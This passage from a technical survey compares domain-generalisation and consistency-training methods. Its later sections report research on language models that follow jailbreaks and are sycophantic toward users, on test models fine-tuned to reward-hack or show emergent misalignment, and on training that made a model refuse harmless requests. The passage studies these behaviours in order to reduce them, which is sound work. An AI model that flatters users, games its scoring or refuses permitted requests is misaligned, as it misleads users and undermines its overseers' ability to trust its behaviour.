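They explain that length, confidence and flattery are correlated and partly informative about quality. When one no longer raises the reward, the policy can raise its score through another. A deduction for length is cruder than an MMD penalty because it adds an opposing bias without making the reward model ignore length. But a penalty on one labelled feature, or an adversary that predicts only that feature, also leaves the other features unconstrained.

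Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of benchmark responses can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias elsewhere or lowers true quality. This holds even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every benchmark response, because the policy will write different responses. None of the 30 published works they reviewed on correcting such biases reported enough evidence to certify success. They recommend optimising at least two different policies against the corrected reward model and tracking length, confidence, flattery and correctness together. Wang and colleagues trained policies against their reward models, but they measured flattery only by counting the phrase they had planted.

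## Comparisons across image domains, hospitals and speakers

In most of the experiments above, the groups in the test data also appeared in training. A hospital that installs a diagnostic model is usually a new group, and its scanners and stains affect every image in ways absent from the training data. Researchers call each source of data a *domain*. In *domain generalisation*, the forbidden feature is the domain itself, and a model is trained on several domains so that it works on one absent from training.

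The baseline is *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), ordinary training on the pooled data from all domains. An invariance method has to beat ERM to justify its extra settings.

### Domain-adversarial networks, CORAL and IRM

Domain-adversarial networks (DANN) are the gradient-reversal networks of Ganin and colleagues. If $\theta_y$ and $\theta_d$ are the parameters of the label and domain classifiers, training seeks a solution of

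$$\min_{\theta_f,\,\theta_y}\;\max_{\theta_d}\;\; L_y(\theta_f, \theta_y) - \lambda L_d(\theta_f, \theta_d)$$

The method was designed for training with unlabelled examples from a known target domain. In domain generalisation, the adversary is trained only on data from the training domains, so the invariance has to extend to an unseen domain.

CORAL is a fixed penalty on differences between covariance matrices, which *Deep CORAL* (2016) applied to the activations of deep networks. For two domains, *A Survey of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Visual Recognition* (2021) gives it as

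$$D = \frac{1}{4d^2}\,\|C_1 - C_2\|_F^2$$

where $d$ is the number of activations, $C_1$ and $C_2$ are their covariance matrices, and the squared norm adds up the squared differences between entries. In the earlier example of two groups with equal means and variances of 1 and 4, this penalty is 2.25, so CORAL detects a difference that LEACE misses. *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) acknowledges that it captures nothing beyond these second-order statistics. Suppose one domain's activation is always +1 or −1, equally often, and the other's is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The penalty is zero, but a flexible classifier could tell the domains apart almost every time.

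*Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), does not try to hide the domain. It looks for activations on which one classifier is the best possible classifier in every training domain. The idea is that a misleading feature, such as a stain that correlates with cancer at only one hospital, would need a different classifier at each hospital. With $\Phi$ as the feature extractor, $\beta$ as the classifier and $R^e$ as the loss in domain $e$, the practical version is

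$$\min_{\Phi,\,\beta}\; \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\Big[R^e(\Phi, \beta) + \lambda\,\big\|\nabla_\beta R^e(\Phi, \beta)\big\|^2\Big]$$

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) adds a fixed penalty on the gradient of the loss in each domain with respect to the classifier. The gradient is zero when no small change to the classifier would improve it in that domain. A model can satisfy this penalty while its activations still reveal the domain.

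### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared these methods in a shared test suite called DomainBed. It has seven image datasets, each divided into domains, such as the photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches in PACS. The researchers hid one domain at a time and trained on the rest. They tried 20 random combinations of settings per method for each hidden domain and repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in all.

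They chose among the 20 combinations in three ways: accuracy on held-out images from the training domains, accuracy on training domains left out one at a time, or accuracy on the hidden domain itself. The third is not a fair test, because a developer would not have that data, but it indicates how much accuracy could improve with better tuning. The table gives average accuracy on the hidden domains.

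| Method | Tuned on held-out images | Tuned on a left-out training domain | Tuned on the hidden domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| DANN | 66.4% | 61.2% | 68.2% |
| DANN, matching within each class | 66.1% | 61.1% | 68.7% |
| MMD penalty | 66.8% | 64.7% | 69.4% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |

No method beat the average of ordinary training (ERM) by more than one point. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's ERM networks also beat the best published results on all four datasets where they made that comparison. On Office-Home, a set of pictures of everyday objects, ERM reached 67.5%, compared with a published 65.5%. They credit a larger network, altered copies of the training images, careful tuning and, on one dataset, more training data. Most of the gains that earlier papers had claimed over ERM disappeared when ERM networks were trained as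 carefully as the others.

Some of the differences between averages come mainly from two artificial datasets of handwritten digits. When the researchers tuned on a left-out domain, DANN scored 89.1% on rotated digits, compared with 98.0% for ERM. DANN's standard error was 5.5 points, so some of its runs probably did very badly. The MMD penalty's lead over ERM in average accuracy with the same tuning method comes entirely from coloured digits, a dataset where the relationship between colour and label changes between domains.

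IRM's advantage over ERM on the coloured digits depended on how the settings were chosen. With settings chosen on the hidden domain, IRM reached 70.2% and ERM 58.5%. With settings chosen on held-out training images, IRM reached 51.8% and ERM 52.0%. Some of IRM's settings made the model less dependent on colour, but selecting by accuracy on the training domains did not find them.

Later results show no clear winner. On the five datasets without digits, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) lists averages of 64.6% for CORAL, 63.3% for ERM, 62.6% for DANN and 61.6% for IRM. CORAL's lead is fragile, though. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) reports a rerun on Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs from different camera locations, in which CORAL scored 41.6%, six points below its published figure, and ERM scored 49.0%. On PACS,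 *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) lists a 2025 method at 86.5%, one point above ERM. In pathology, *Domain Generalization in Computational Pathology* (2023) reports that CORAL and DANN tied at 79.2 on detecting dividing cells across five tumour types.

Training with a fixed penalty can also be unreliable. Chevalley and colleagues report that models trained with the MMD penalty averaged 23.4% accuracy on DomainNet, the largest of the seven datasets, with a standard error of 9.5 points. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had reported 39.3% with the same penalty and tuning rule. Chevalley and colleagues' proposal, comparing mixed batches, raised the average to 38.9% and cut the standard error to 0.8 points.

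### When IRM accepts a misleading feature

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, explain why IRM might do no better than ERM even with unlimited data. In their model, some features relate to the label in the same way in every domain, while others, the *environmental features*, relate to it differently across domains. They prove that in the linear case, IRM finds the right predictor if there are more training domains than environmental features. If there aren't, the best solution under IRM relies on environmental features.

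Suppose, for example, that there are two training hospitals and two environmental features, each with random noise of variance 1. At hospital A, feature 1 averages +1 for sick patients and −1 for healthy ones, and feature 2 is pure noise. At hospital B, the features swap roles. Neither feature is reliable alone, but their sum has the same relationship with illness at both hospitals. The same classifier on the sum is therefore best at both, and IRM's penalty on it is zero. Adding the sum to the genuinely reliable features also lowers the training loss, so IRM's objective is lower when the model uses it.

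The sum alone gives the right diagnosis 76% of the time at either training hospital, but only 8% of the time at a new hospital where both features are reversed. A third training hospital with feature 1 reversed and feature 2 uninformative would have ruled out every such combination. But images can have very many environmental features, and most datasets have only a few domains.

More domains help less when the model is nonlinear. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that ignores the environmental features on nearly all the training data and uses them elsewhere. Its IRM loss is almost as low as possible, but in a domain far enough from the training domains, it behaves like an ordinary ERM model. If the correlations there are reversed, its accuracy is close to zero. IRM's objective therefore doesn't rule out this predictor, though the proof doesn't show that training would find it.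 The same theorems apply to several proposed replacements for IRM.

### Hiding the old domains but not the new one

A domain adversary has a similar limitation, because it learns to distinguish only the domains it was trained on. In *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021) measured this by training new linear classifiers. They compared how well the classifiers identified the training domains with how well they identified domains in a mixture of training and unseen ones.

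On a version of the coloured digits in which each domain had its own random colour for each digit, DANN, CORAL, IRM and even ERM made the training domains indistinguishable. But the unseen domains remained easy to identify, and the error on them was usually above 80%. The exception was a fixed penalty that uses kernels to measure the dependence between activations and domain among examples with the same label. At one strength, it made the unseen domains indistinguishable too, and the test error fell to 9%, the same as the training error. At greater strengths, the activations collapsed and the training error rose.

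*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten large models that turn tissue images into activations for other software to use. Classifiers using these activations identified an image's medical centre more accurately than its cancer type. When the cancer classifiers made mistakes, they tended to confuse an image with images of other cancers from the same centre.

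Zhang (2025), in *Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models*, added a small network trained with gradient reversal to 11 such models. Zhang scored the hospital classifiers by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. For UNI2-h, the AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.51, while accuracy at distinguishing two breast cancers stayed at 92%. For Phikon-v2, the AUC fell only from 0.99 to 0.76, which means much of the hospital information remained.

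Even the result for UNI2-h is weaker than it looks. Its hospital classifier was right 19% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing among the four hospitals. Zhang does not report whether this was a newly trained classifier or the one used as the adversary, and Elazar and Goldberg's tweet experiments showed that the adversary's own accuracy can be misleading. The images also came from only 80 slides. Every hospital in the test data had contributed to training, so the experiment can't show whether the method helps at a new hospital.

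### Removal without better accuracy

Speech recognition allows an unusually direct test of whether invariance causes any improvement that follows adversarial training. A recogniser should transcribe the same words whoever says them, so the speaker's identity is the forbidden feature. In *To Reverse the Gradient or Not*, Adi, Zeghidour and colleagues (2018) trained one set of networks to hide the speaker with gradient reversal and another set to identify the speaker as a second task. The two sets had the same architecture and differed mainly in the sign of the gradient from the speaker classifier. The training data was 81.5 hours of newspaper text read aloud by 283 speakers.

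| Training | Word errors, development set | Word errors, test set |
|---|---|---|
| Transcription only | 9.7% | 5.9% |
| Also identifying the speaker | 9.8–10.1% | 5.7–5.9% |
| Also hiding the speaker | 9.8–10.0% | 5.6–5.8% |

The ranges cover three places to attach the speaker classifier. Training the network to hide the speaker appeared to help slightly on the test set, but training it to identify the speaker, which should have the opposite effect, helped almost as much. Adi and colleagues suggest that both act as general constraints on the network. If so, a small gain after adversarial training is not evidence that invariance caused the gain. Few of the image and medical studies include a control like this.

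There may also have been little speaker information left to remove. In a network trained only to transcribe, new classifiers identified the speaker less accurately at each deeper layer tested, so ordinary training had already discarded much of this information. Adding 35 hours of untranscribed speech from another 132 speakers to the adversarial training reduced the letter error rate on the test set from 4.9% to between 4.6% and 4.7%, but the word error rate rose slightly.

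The adversarial version also needed more careful training, because reversing the gradient from the start could make the network diverge. The researchers therefore trained the recogniser first, then the speaker classifier alone, then both together.

### Losing useful information

Camelyon17 is a set of 450,000 small images of lymph node tissue from five hospitals, and the task is to detect tumours. Galstyan and colleagues trained on three hospitals and found that, unlike with the coloured digits, invariance carried over to the unseen hospitals. But as the hospitals became harder to distinguish, even a new linear classifier trained on the features with labels from the unseen hospitals became worse at separating tumour from healthy tissue. This also happened with ERM as training went on.

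Galstyan and colleagues then froze a network that had learned from everyday photographs and trained only a linear tumour classifier on its activations. This classifier was wrong about 7.7% of the images from the test hospital, compared with 28.7% for a network trained from scratch, even though the frozen activations clearly revealed the hospital. The frozen network also had a different architecture and much more training data, so the comparison doesn't prove that invariance hurt accuracy. They say the causal link is unclear. The comparison does show that a model can work well at a new hospital even when its activations reveal which hospital an image came from.

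Chevalley and colleagues also tested fixed penalties on Camelyon17. ERM scored 70.3% at the new hospital, the MMD penalty 64.6%, IRM 64.2% and CORAL 59.5%. The uncertainties were 6 to 11 points, too large to rank the methods. The results are clearer on RxRx1, where the model has to identify which of 1,139 genetic treatments a cell received while ignoring differences between experimental batches. ERM scored 29.9%, CORAL 28.4%, the MMD penalty 28.2% and IRM only 9.9%, with uncertainties of 1.4 points or less.

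A general explanation in *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) is that adding a penalty raises the ordinary training loss, which can do more harm than the invariance does good. The paper proposes instead reducing the penalty only as far as possible without raising that loss.

Corrections applied to a finished model can have the same drawback. ComBat is a standard statistical method that estimates how each hospital shifts and scales the activations, then reverses these changes. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) tested it in 48 combinations of pathology model, classifier and dataset, using a score that combines accuracy with robustness to hospital shortcuts. The score fell in 34 of the combinations, and the average change across all 48 was a drop of 0.63 points.

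*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports a better trade-off. Contrastive training makes the activations of matching images more similar and those of other images less similar, without an adversary. It made every model tested more robust to differences between medical centres, raising a robustness index by 0.05 to 0.37. After fine-tuning, however, an image's nearest neighbours in a large public cancer archive were slightly less likely to share its class, so some useful information was lost here too.

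### Patients' groups in chest X-rays

In chest X-rays, the forbidden feature is often the patient's race, sex or age. In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022) tested an adversary and two fixed penalties on the same task. One penalty matched the full distributions of scores with MMD, and the other matched only their means. All three compared patients with the same diagnosis, so the aim was equal error rates across groups.

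At high strengths, all three methods closed the gaps between groups by making the classifier worse for everyone. It ranked sick and healthy patients less accurately, and its probabilities became less reliable. No method improved any measure for any group at any strength, and none beat ordinary training on data with equal numbers from each group. The models were much less accurate for older patients to begin with. If X-rays of older patients are harder to read, the easiest way to equalise error rates is to make more mistakes on younger patients. Zhang and colleagues tested the models on patients from the same datasets they had trained on, so their results don't cover new hospitals.

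Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 models on X-rays from Boston and tested them on five datasets from other hospitals in the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Their *fairness gap* is the difference between two groups' rates of the more harmful mistake, such as declaring a sick patient healthy.

Models with a small gap in Boston did not reliably have a small gap elsewhere. Across 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient attribute, the correlation between the gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere was negative in five and weakly positive in three. Selecting models whose activations contained the least information about the patient's group, measured with a newly trained classifier on the Boston data, gave smaller gaps at the new sites than selecting models with the smallest gap in Boston.

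DANN had the smallest average gap of the six training methods at the new sites. The other methods included ERM and two that rebalance the data. This is the best evidence in these comparisons that removing a feature helps in a new setting, but it is less certain than the published p-value of about $10^{-117}$ suggests. The averages cover only 42 combinations of dataset, diagnosis and attribute, too few to produce such a small p-value. The test seems to have compared 1,000 random resamples of those combinations, and drawing more would make the p-value even smaller without adding evidence.

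DANN made errors more even across groups at the new hospitals, but Yang and colleagues do not report that it diagnosed patients there better. They considered only models whose overall accuracy in Boston was close to ERM's. In Boston, fairer models often had less reliable probabilities for some groups. More recent work does not always test models at new hospitals. *AdFair-CLIP* (2025), for example, trains a chest X-ray model adversarially but evaluates it on 450 images from one of its training sources. Yang and colleagues did not test MMD or CORAL, so it is unknown whether a fixed penalty would make errors as even at new hospitals as DANN did.

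## Consistency penalties against misleading cues in prompts

Most fixed-penalty work on language models now uses consistency training, which compares matched pairs of prompts, because developers can make a pair by deleting a cue from a prompt. The methods in the hospital studies compare groups of different images, since nobody can produce the X-ray that another hospital's scanner would have taken of the same patient.

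### How the five penalties work

In a typical training pair from Irpan and colleagues, the clean prompt is "What is 2+2?" with the options (A) 5 and (B) 4. The wrapped prompt is the same except that it opens with "I like answer A, but what do you think?"

Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) uses the original model's recorded answer to the clean prompt as the target for the wrapped prompt. If that answer is (B) and the model gives it a probability of 40% when the prompt includes the user's opinion, the loss is $-\ln 0.4 = 0.92$. At a probability of 95%, the loss is 0.05.

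Activation consistency training (ACT) trains the model so that its activations on the wrapped prompt match those on the clean prompt, using a penalty on the difference that doesn't depend on any answer. The penalty applies only to the tokens that both prompts share at the end, here the question and its options. In the wrapped prompt, these tokens come after the user's opinion, so the opinion can affect their activations. If the penalty reached zero, the first answer token would have the same probabilities for both prompts. Later answer tokens could still draw on the opinion directly, because the penalty doesn't cover the opinion's own tokens.

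Attention consistency training (AttCT) compares attention patterns instead. Each layer of a transformer has several *attention heads*, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. AttCT penalises the Jensen-Shannon divergence between each head's attention over the question when the prompt includes the cue and when it doesn't. This constrains which tokens a head attends to, but not what information it copies from them.

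Rate-matching consistency training (RMCT) uses reinforcement learning and considers only how often the model gives the cued answer. For each question, it samples many answers to both prompts. Let $\hat p$ be the share that give the cued letter with the cue and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the share without it. Each answer to the wrapped prompt earns the reward

$$r = -(\hat p - p_{\text{ref}})(y - \hat p)$$

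where $y$ is 1 if the answer is the cued letter and 0 if not. Suppose the model picks (A) 60% of the time with the user's opinion and 10% without it. Answering (A) then earns −0.2 and answering (B) earns +0.3. If training overshoots and the model picks (A) less often with the opinion than without it, the signs flip and (A) earns more. The reward is zero when the rates match. A model can also match the rates by giving the same letter to every question, and several runs by Gupta and colleagues collapsed in this way.

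Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, introduced a fifth method, OPCT. *On-policy* means that the model trains on responses it produces at the current stage of training. At each step it writes a response $y$ to the wrapped prompt, and a frozen copy of the original model scores every token of that response as if it had followed the clean prompt:

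$$\delta_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x_{\text{wrapped}}) - \log \pi_{\theta_0}(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x_{\text{clean}})$$

A token with a probability of 80% under the current model and 10% under the frozen one has $\delta_t = \ln 8 \approx 2.1$, so training makes it less likely. The sum of these terms, averaged over the model's own responses, is the KL divergence from the new model to the original. BCT minimises the same divergence in the opposite direction, on text that the original model wrote. The direction matters for models that reason at length. If the user's opinion leads a model to start with "The user suggests A, so", BCT's recorded answers will rarely contain that opening, so BCT will rarely train the model to recover from it. OPCT trains on the opening for as long as the model keeps writing it.

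### Sycophancy and jailbreaks in Gemma and Gemini

Before training with ACT, Irpan and colleagues tested whether matching activations would help. They ran Gemma 2 2B on wrapped prompts and overwrote its activations at every layer and prompt token with those from the clean prompt. The model avoided the user's wrong answer 86% of the time, compared with 49% without overwriting. Overwriting a single layer raised the rate to only 65%.

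The remaining 14% is about what ordinary mistakes would produce. Gemma 2 2B gets 39% of these questions wrong without any cue. If its mistakes fall evenly on the three wrong options, 13% of its answers will match the user's suggestion by chance. Overwriting the activations therefore removed nearly all of the cue's effect.

Irpan and colleagues do not explain why the model's behaviour diverged when they trained it to match activations at every token. One possible reason is that the cue's tokens have no counterpart in the clean prompt, so they have no sensible target.

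They then trained four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its reasoning mode off. For sycophancy, the training questions came from three sets of science and reasoning problems, and the test questions came from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. For jailbreaks, they trained each model on 830 to 1,330 harmful requests that it refused when asked plainly but answered when jailbroken. The table shows how often each model avoided the user's wrong answer, and how often jailbreaks succeeded on one of the two test sets.

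| Model | Avoids wrong answer, untrained | ACT | BCT | Jailbreaks succeed, untrained | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 64.0% | 61.7% | 54.4% | 16.9% | 2.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 82.4% | 80.0% | 71.3% | 13.5% | 3.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 73.3% | 74.0% | 88.8% | 72.4% | 33.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 80.1% | 79.5% | 76.4% | 56.3% | 11.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 86.7% | 89.2% | 67.8% | 52.2% | 2.9% |

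ACT and BCT reduced sycophancy by similar amounts, but both reduced it much less than overwriting activations did. On Gemma 2 2B, ACT achieved about two fifths of the improvement from overwriting, and BCT about a third. The gains on Gemini were small, and ACT's was within the margin of error.

BCT stopped far more jailbreaks, but it also made Gemini refuse more harmless requests that looked harmful. On one set of 105 such requests, the share Gemini answered fell from 98% to 73% with BCT and to 95% with ACT. Irpan and colleagues included no harmless requests in the training data, and they expect that adding some would fix most of this problem.

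BCT and ACT seem to change the model in different ways. During BCT on Gemma 3 4B, the activations for the two prompts moved further apart, and ACT barely reduced BCT's loss. Training with both at once stopped no more jailbreaks than BCT alone.

The results also depended on whose answers the model was trained to copy. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini on answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model, Gemini became more sycophantic and its score on the unmodified exam dropped from 90% to 66%. When they trained it on its own answers, it scored 89%.

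### Correct cues lose their influence too

Irpan and colleagues tested sycophancy only with users who suggested wrong answers. A model that ignores every suggestion gets a perfect score on such a test, even though users are sometimes right. In October 2026, Gupta and colleagues tested both correct and wrong suggestions. They trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with BCT, ACT, AttCT and RMCT on the same 1,213 multiple-choice questions, placing a suggested answer before each question. They recorded predictions before each experiment, and 14 of the 27 scored outcomes matched them.

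All four methods reduced the effect of the cue used in training. The table shows the share of questions on which a wrong cue made the model switch to the cued answer, counting only questions it answers correctly without a cue. The new cues were of five types not used in training, such as a planted earlier answer or a written argument for a wrong option.

| Training | Gemma, trained cue | Gemma, new cues | Llama, trained cue | Llama, new cues |
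|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 54.6% | 55.5% | 42.1% |
| BCT | 11.6% | 42.1% | 35.0% | 42.1% |
| ACT | 24.1% | 47.9% | 23.6% | 32.6% |
| AttCT | 25.7% | 48.6% | 27.4% | 34.8% |
| RMCT | 9.1% | 28.2% | 4.2% | 18.8% |

The effect on new cues was weaker, and BCT made Llama more likely to follow one of them, a written argument for a wrong option (74% of the time, up from 51%). RMCT did best on both models, but part of its lead on Gemma came from a bias towards answering (D). After RMCT, Gemma chose (D) on 54% of questions with no cue, and a model that favours one letter is less likely to follow cues that name the others.

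To test whether training was selective, Gupta and colleagues took questions that a model got wrong without a suggestion and suggested either the right answer or a different wrong one. Before training, the models followed 58% to 66% of right suggestions and 56% to 59% of wrong ones. After ACT, Llama followed 18% of right suggestions and 15% of wrong ones. After BCT, Gemma followed 6% and 5%. Across all four methods and both models, the drops in the two rates differed by at most 7 percentage points.

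The objectives make this outcome likely. Each of them reaches its minimum when the model behaves as if the cue were absent, and none contains the correct answer. Suppose a model gets a question right 40% of the time alone and 90% of the time after a user suggests the right answer. Counting only right and wrong answers, BCT's divergence is then

$$0.4 \ln\frac{0.4}{0.9} + 0.6 \ln\frac{0.6}{0.1} \approx 0.75$$

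Training can bring this to zero only by returning the model to 40% accuracy. In the experiment's training data, the cue named the correct answer for 239 questions, and Gemma's own recorded answer was wrong for 144 of those. For these 144, BCT trained Gemma to reject the correct suggestion and repeat its wrong answer.

The loss of selectivity matters less here because these models were already almost as likely to follow a wrong suggestion as a right one. The training cues were also right only 20% of the time, no better than guessing among four or five options, so ignoring them was close to the best policy for that data. It would matter more with real users, who are often right about things the model gets wrong. There is also some evidence of this loss in larger models. Gupta and colleagues cite *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026), which trained two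 32-billion-parameter reasoning models on a target equivalent to BCT's and found that they agreed less with users who suggested the correct answer.

### Cues in a different place

A consistency penalty should work wherever the cue appears, because moving a cue does not make it more informative. Gupta and colleagues put the same cues at four places in each prompt and measured how much each method reduced the models' tendency to follow wrong cues. A negative figure means the model followed wrong cues more often after training than before.

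| Method | Before the question (as in training) | Before the options | After the options | At the very end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCT, Gemma | 95% | 89% | 40% | 18% |
| ACT, Gemma | 92% | 79% | 13% | 9% |
| AttCT, Gemma | 91% | 78% | 6% | 3% |
| RMCT, Gemma | 92% | 92% | 54% | 38% |
| BCT, Llama | 72% | 46% | −15% | −21% |
| ACT, Llama | 93% | 70% | 10% | 7% |
| AttCT, Llama | 92% | 67% | 7% | 5% |
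| RMCT, Llama | 97% | 92% | 75% | 62% |

Only RMCT on Llama kept most of its effect after the options. Gemma's preference for (D) again accounts for much of its RMCT figures. A stricter count that adjusts for this preference reduces them to 18% just after the options and 10% at the end.

When Gupta and colleagues compared only cues that the original Llama followed about equally often, ACT still removed 82% of the effect of cues placed before the options and 17% of the effect of cues placed after them. The gap therefore isn't explained by late cues being stronger on average. New wordings didn't matter much either.

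The way transformers process text may explain why a cue's position matters. Each token can draw only on the tokens before it. A cue at the start can reach the answer through the question and the options, and training can reduce how much of the cue's influence passes through those tokens. A cue placed after the options can't affect them. It influences the last few tokens directly, and training on early cues may do little to prevent that.

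### The heads that carry the cue

Gupta and colleagues had earlier found a few attention heads through which cues affect the answer. *Reader* heads attend to the cued letter from the position where the model answers, and *writer* heads pass much of the cue's effect on to the answer. This circuit already exists in base models.

Gupta and colleagues used patching to test whether the errors left after consistency training still depended on the circuit. On prompts where a cue still misled the trained model, they replaced the activations of seven heads in Gemma, or three in Llama, with their values from the clean prompt. This corrected 60% to 91% of the errors, depending on the method and model, compared with 82% on Gemma and 65% on Llama before training. Patching random heads from the same layers never corrected more than 12%.

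They also copied the trained attention weights into the original model, one block of layers at a time, to find where the improvement came from. For ACT and AttCT, copying either of the two blocks before the circuit reproduced 49% to 73% of the trained model's improvement, while copying the layers after the circuit reproduced at most 8%. On prompts that ACT and AttCT had fixed, Gemma's early reader heads attended about a fifth less to the cue. These methods therefore seem to weaken the signal before it reaches the circuit. BCT on Llama was a partial exception, since copying the layers after the circuit reproduced a quarter of its improvement.

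This is consistent with the evidence from Irpan and colleagues that ACT and BCT work differently, because that evidence came from training curves, which do not measure this circuit. Two methods can change a model in different ways and still leave the same heads in use. Any cue that the training did not weaken can still act through those heads, which would help explain why the effect carried over so poorly to new cues and positions.

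### Better training examples

In this experiment, every cue came first so that ACT's penalty would cover the whole question. The original BCT recipe by Chua and colleagues varies the cue's position. When Gupta and colleagues varied it too, BCT's effect on cues at the end of the prompt rose from 18% to 93% on Gemma and from −21% to 55% on Llama. On Llama, however, the effect on cues before the question fell from 72% to 38%. Varying the position did not make either model selective. Gemma became more resistant to both right and wrong suggestions.

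Irpan and colleagues' version of BCT computes the loss only on the answer, whereas Gupta and colleagues' main version also trained the model to predict the text of the prompt. With the answer-only version, Gemma followed wrong cues of new types 19% of the time, compared with 42% under the main version. It also removed 85% of the effect of cues at the end of the prompt, even though every cue in training came at the start. This version also used a learning rate ten times higher and no general instruction data, so it isn't clear which change helped. Either way, the weak results for BCT are partly due to the training setup, although the answer-only model was still unselective.

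Gupta and colleagues also tried to train models directly to follow right cues and ignore wrong ones. One variant of BCT kept the model's own answer when it was correct, substituted the correct answer when the model was wrong and the cue was right, and dropped the remaining examples. On questions it couldn't answer alone, Gemma followed right suggestions 61% of the time and wrong ones 58% before this training, and 21% and 11% after it, so the gap widened in relative terms. But over all four positions, right suggestions still lost slightly more influence than wrong ones, and the variant protected against wrong ones less well than ordinary BCT. A second variant, which shifted the targets towards the cued answer as if the cue were usually right, did no better.

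Some of BCT's effect comes from further fine-tuning rather than from comparing prompts. As a control, Gupta and colleagues trained models on the same answers and instruction data without the cues. On Gemma, this produced two thirds of BCT's reduction in following the trained cue, but on Llama it increased cue following. Without such a control, researchers can credit the prompt comparison for a change that comes from further fine-tuning.

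The improvement mostly survived later training. After 125 steps of fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, the rate at which Gemma with BCT followed the trained cue rose from 12% to 19%. The original Gemma's rate rose from 49% to 59% under the same fine-tuning, so the increase does not seem specific to consistency training.

These experiments used small models that answered with a single letter, whereas RMCT and BCT were designed for models that reason first. Gupta and colleagues also ran RMCT in its developers' setting, where it reduced the model's rate of switching to the cued answer from 65% to 36%, but the developers' model had reached 14%. The ranking of the methods may therefore not hold elsewhere. The lack of selectivity is more likely to hold, because it follows from what the objectives reward.

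### When the clean behaviour is already bad

Consistency training assumes that the model behaves well on the clean prompt. To test what happens when a model behaves badly, Africa and Mani fine-tuned seven open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, into 108 test models that each misbehaved in one of four ways. Some learned *reward hacking*, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. Others learned to confirm whatever answer a user gave to an arithmetic problem. A third group showed *emergent misalignment*, broadly harmful behaviour that follows training on a narrow set of bad examples, in this case risky financial advice. The last group relied on a *spurious correlation* between whether a restaurant review mentioned ambiance and the review's rating.

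They then applied seven consistency methods. ACT and BCT compare a clean prompt with a wrapped one. In the other five, the model produces its own training answers and then selects, filters, revises or scores them. For example, one method samples three answers and keeps the one the model gives the highest average probability per token. The table shows the average change in the rate of misbehaviour, in percentage points, for models of up to 20 billion parameters.

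| Misbehaviour | Five methods using the model's own answers | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −9.1 | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | −1.8 | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | +4.2 | +18.8 | +10.0 |

Reward hacking mostly fell and sycophancy mostly rose. The rise in sycophancy under BCT could be due to chance, since sycophancy fell in 35% of its 20 runs. The rise under ACT is clearer, since sycophancy fell in only 10% of its runs.

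Africa and Mani prove a condition under which selecting answers makes a model worse. Suppose a method samples $k$ answers to a prompt $x$ and keeps the one with the highest score. Let

$$\eta(s) = P(\text{misaligned} \mid \text{score} = s,\, x)$$

Selection moves probability towards high-scoring answers, because the best of several scores tends to be higher than a single score. So if $\eta$ never falls as the score rises, neither selection nor adding more candidates makes misaligned answers rarer. If $\eta$ never rises with the score, neither makes them more common.

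For example, suppose half of a model's answers score high and half score low, and 60% of the high-scoring answers are sycophantic but only 40% of the low-scoring ones are. A random answer is sycophantic 50% of the time. The best of three random answers scores high 7 times out of 8, so it is sycophantic 57.5% of the time.

The condition applies only to methods that pick the highest-scoring answer, which excludes ACT and BCT. It also doesn't explain most of the results for the methods it does cover. In most of the cases that Africa and Mani checked, $\eta$ was nearly flat, varying by less than 10 points. Keeping a single answer with no selection often suppressed reward hacking as much as choosing among several did. They conclude that most of the suppression comes simply from training on the model's own text. Plain self-training left sycophancy almost unchanged on average (−0.7 points), however,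 and four of the five selection and revision methods raised it. They suggest that sycophancy persists because it is a uniform habit, whereas reward hacking takes many different forms and is easier to disrupt.

The results for ACT and BCT need more caution. An appendix reports that the models averaged 28% on MMLU after ACT and 26% after BCT, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. After each of the other five methods, they averaged about 52%. A badly damaged model would also stop exploiting flaws in a scoring system, so damage may explain part of the large fall in reward hacking. However, the appendix's figures are not fully consistent, because it also gives an overall average of 37% for the runs with those five methods.

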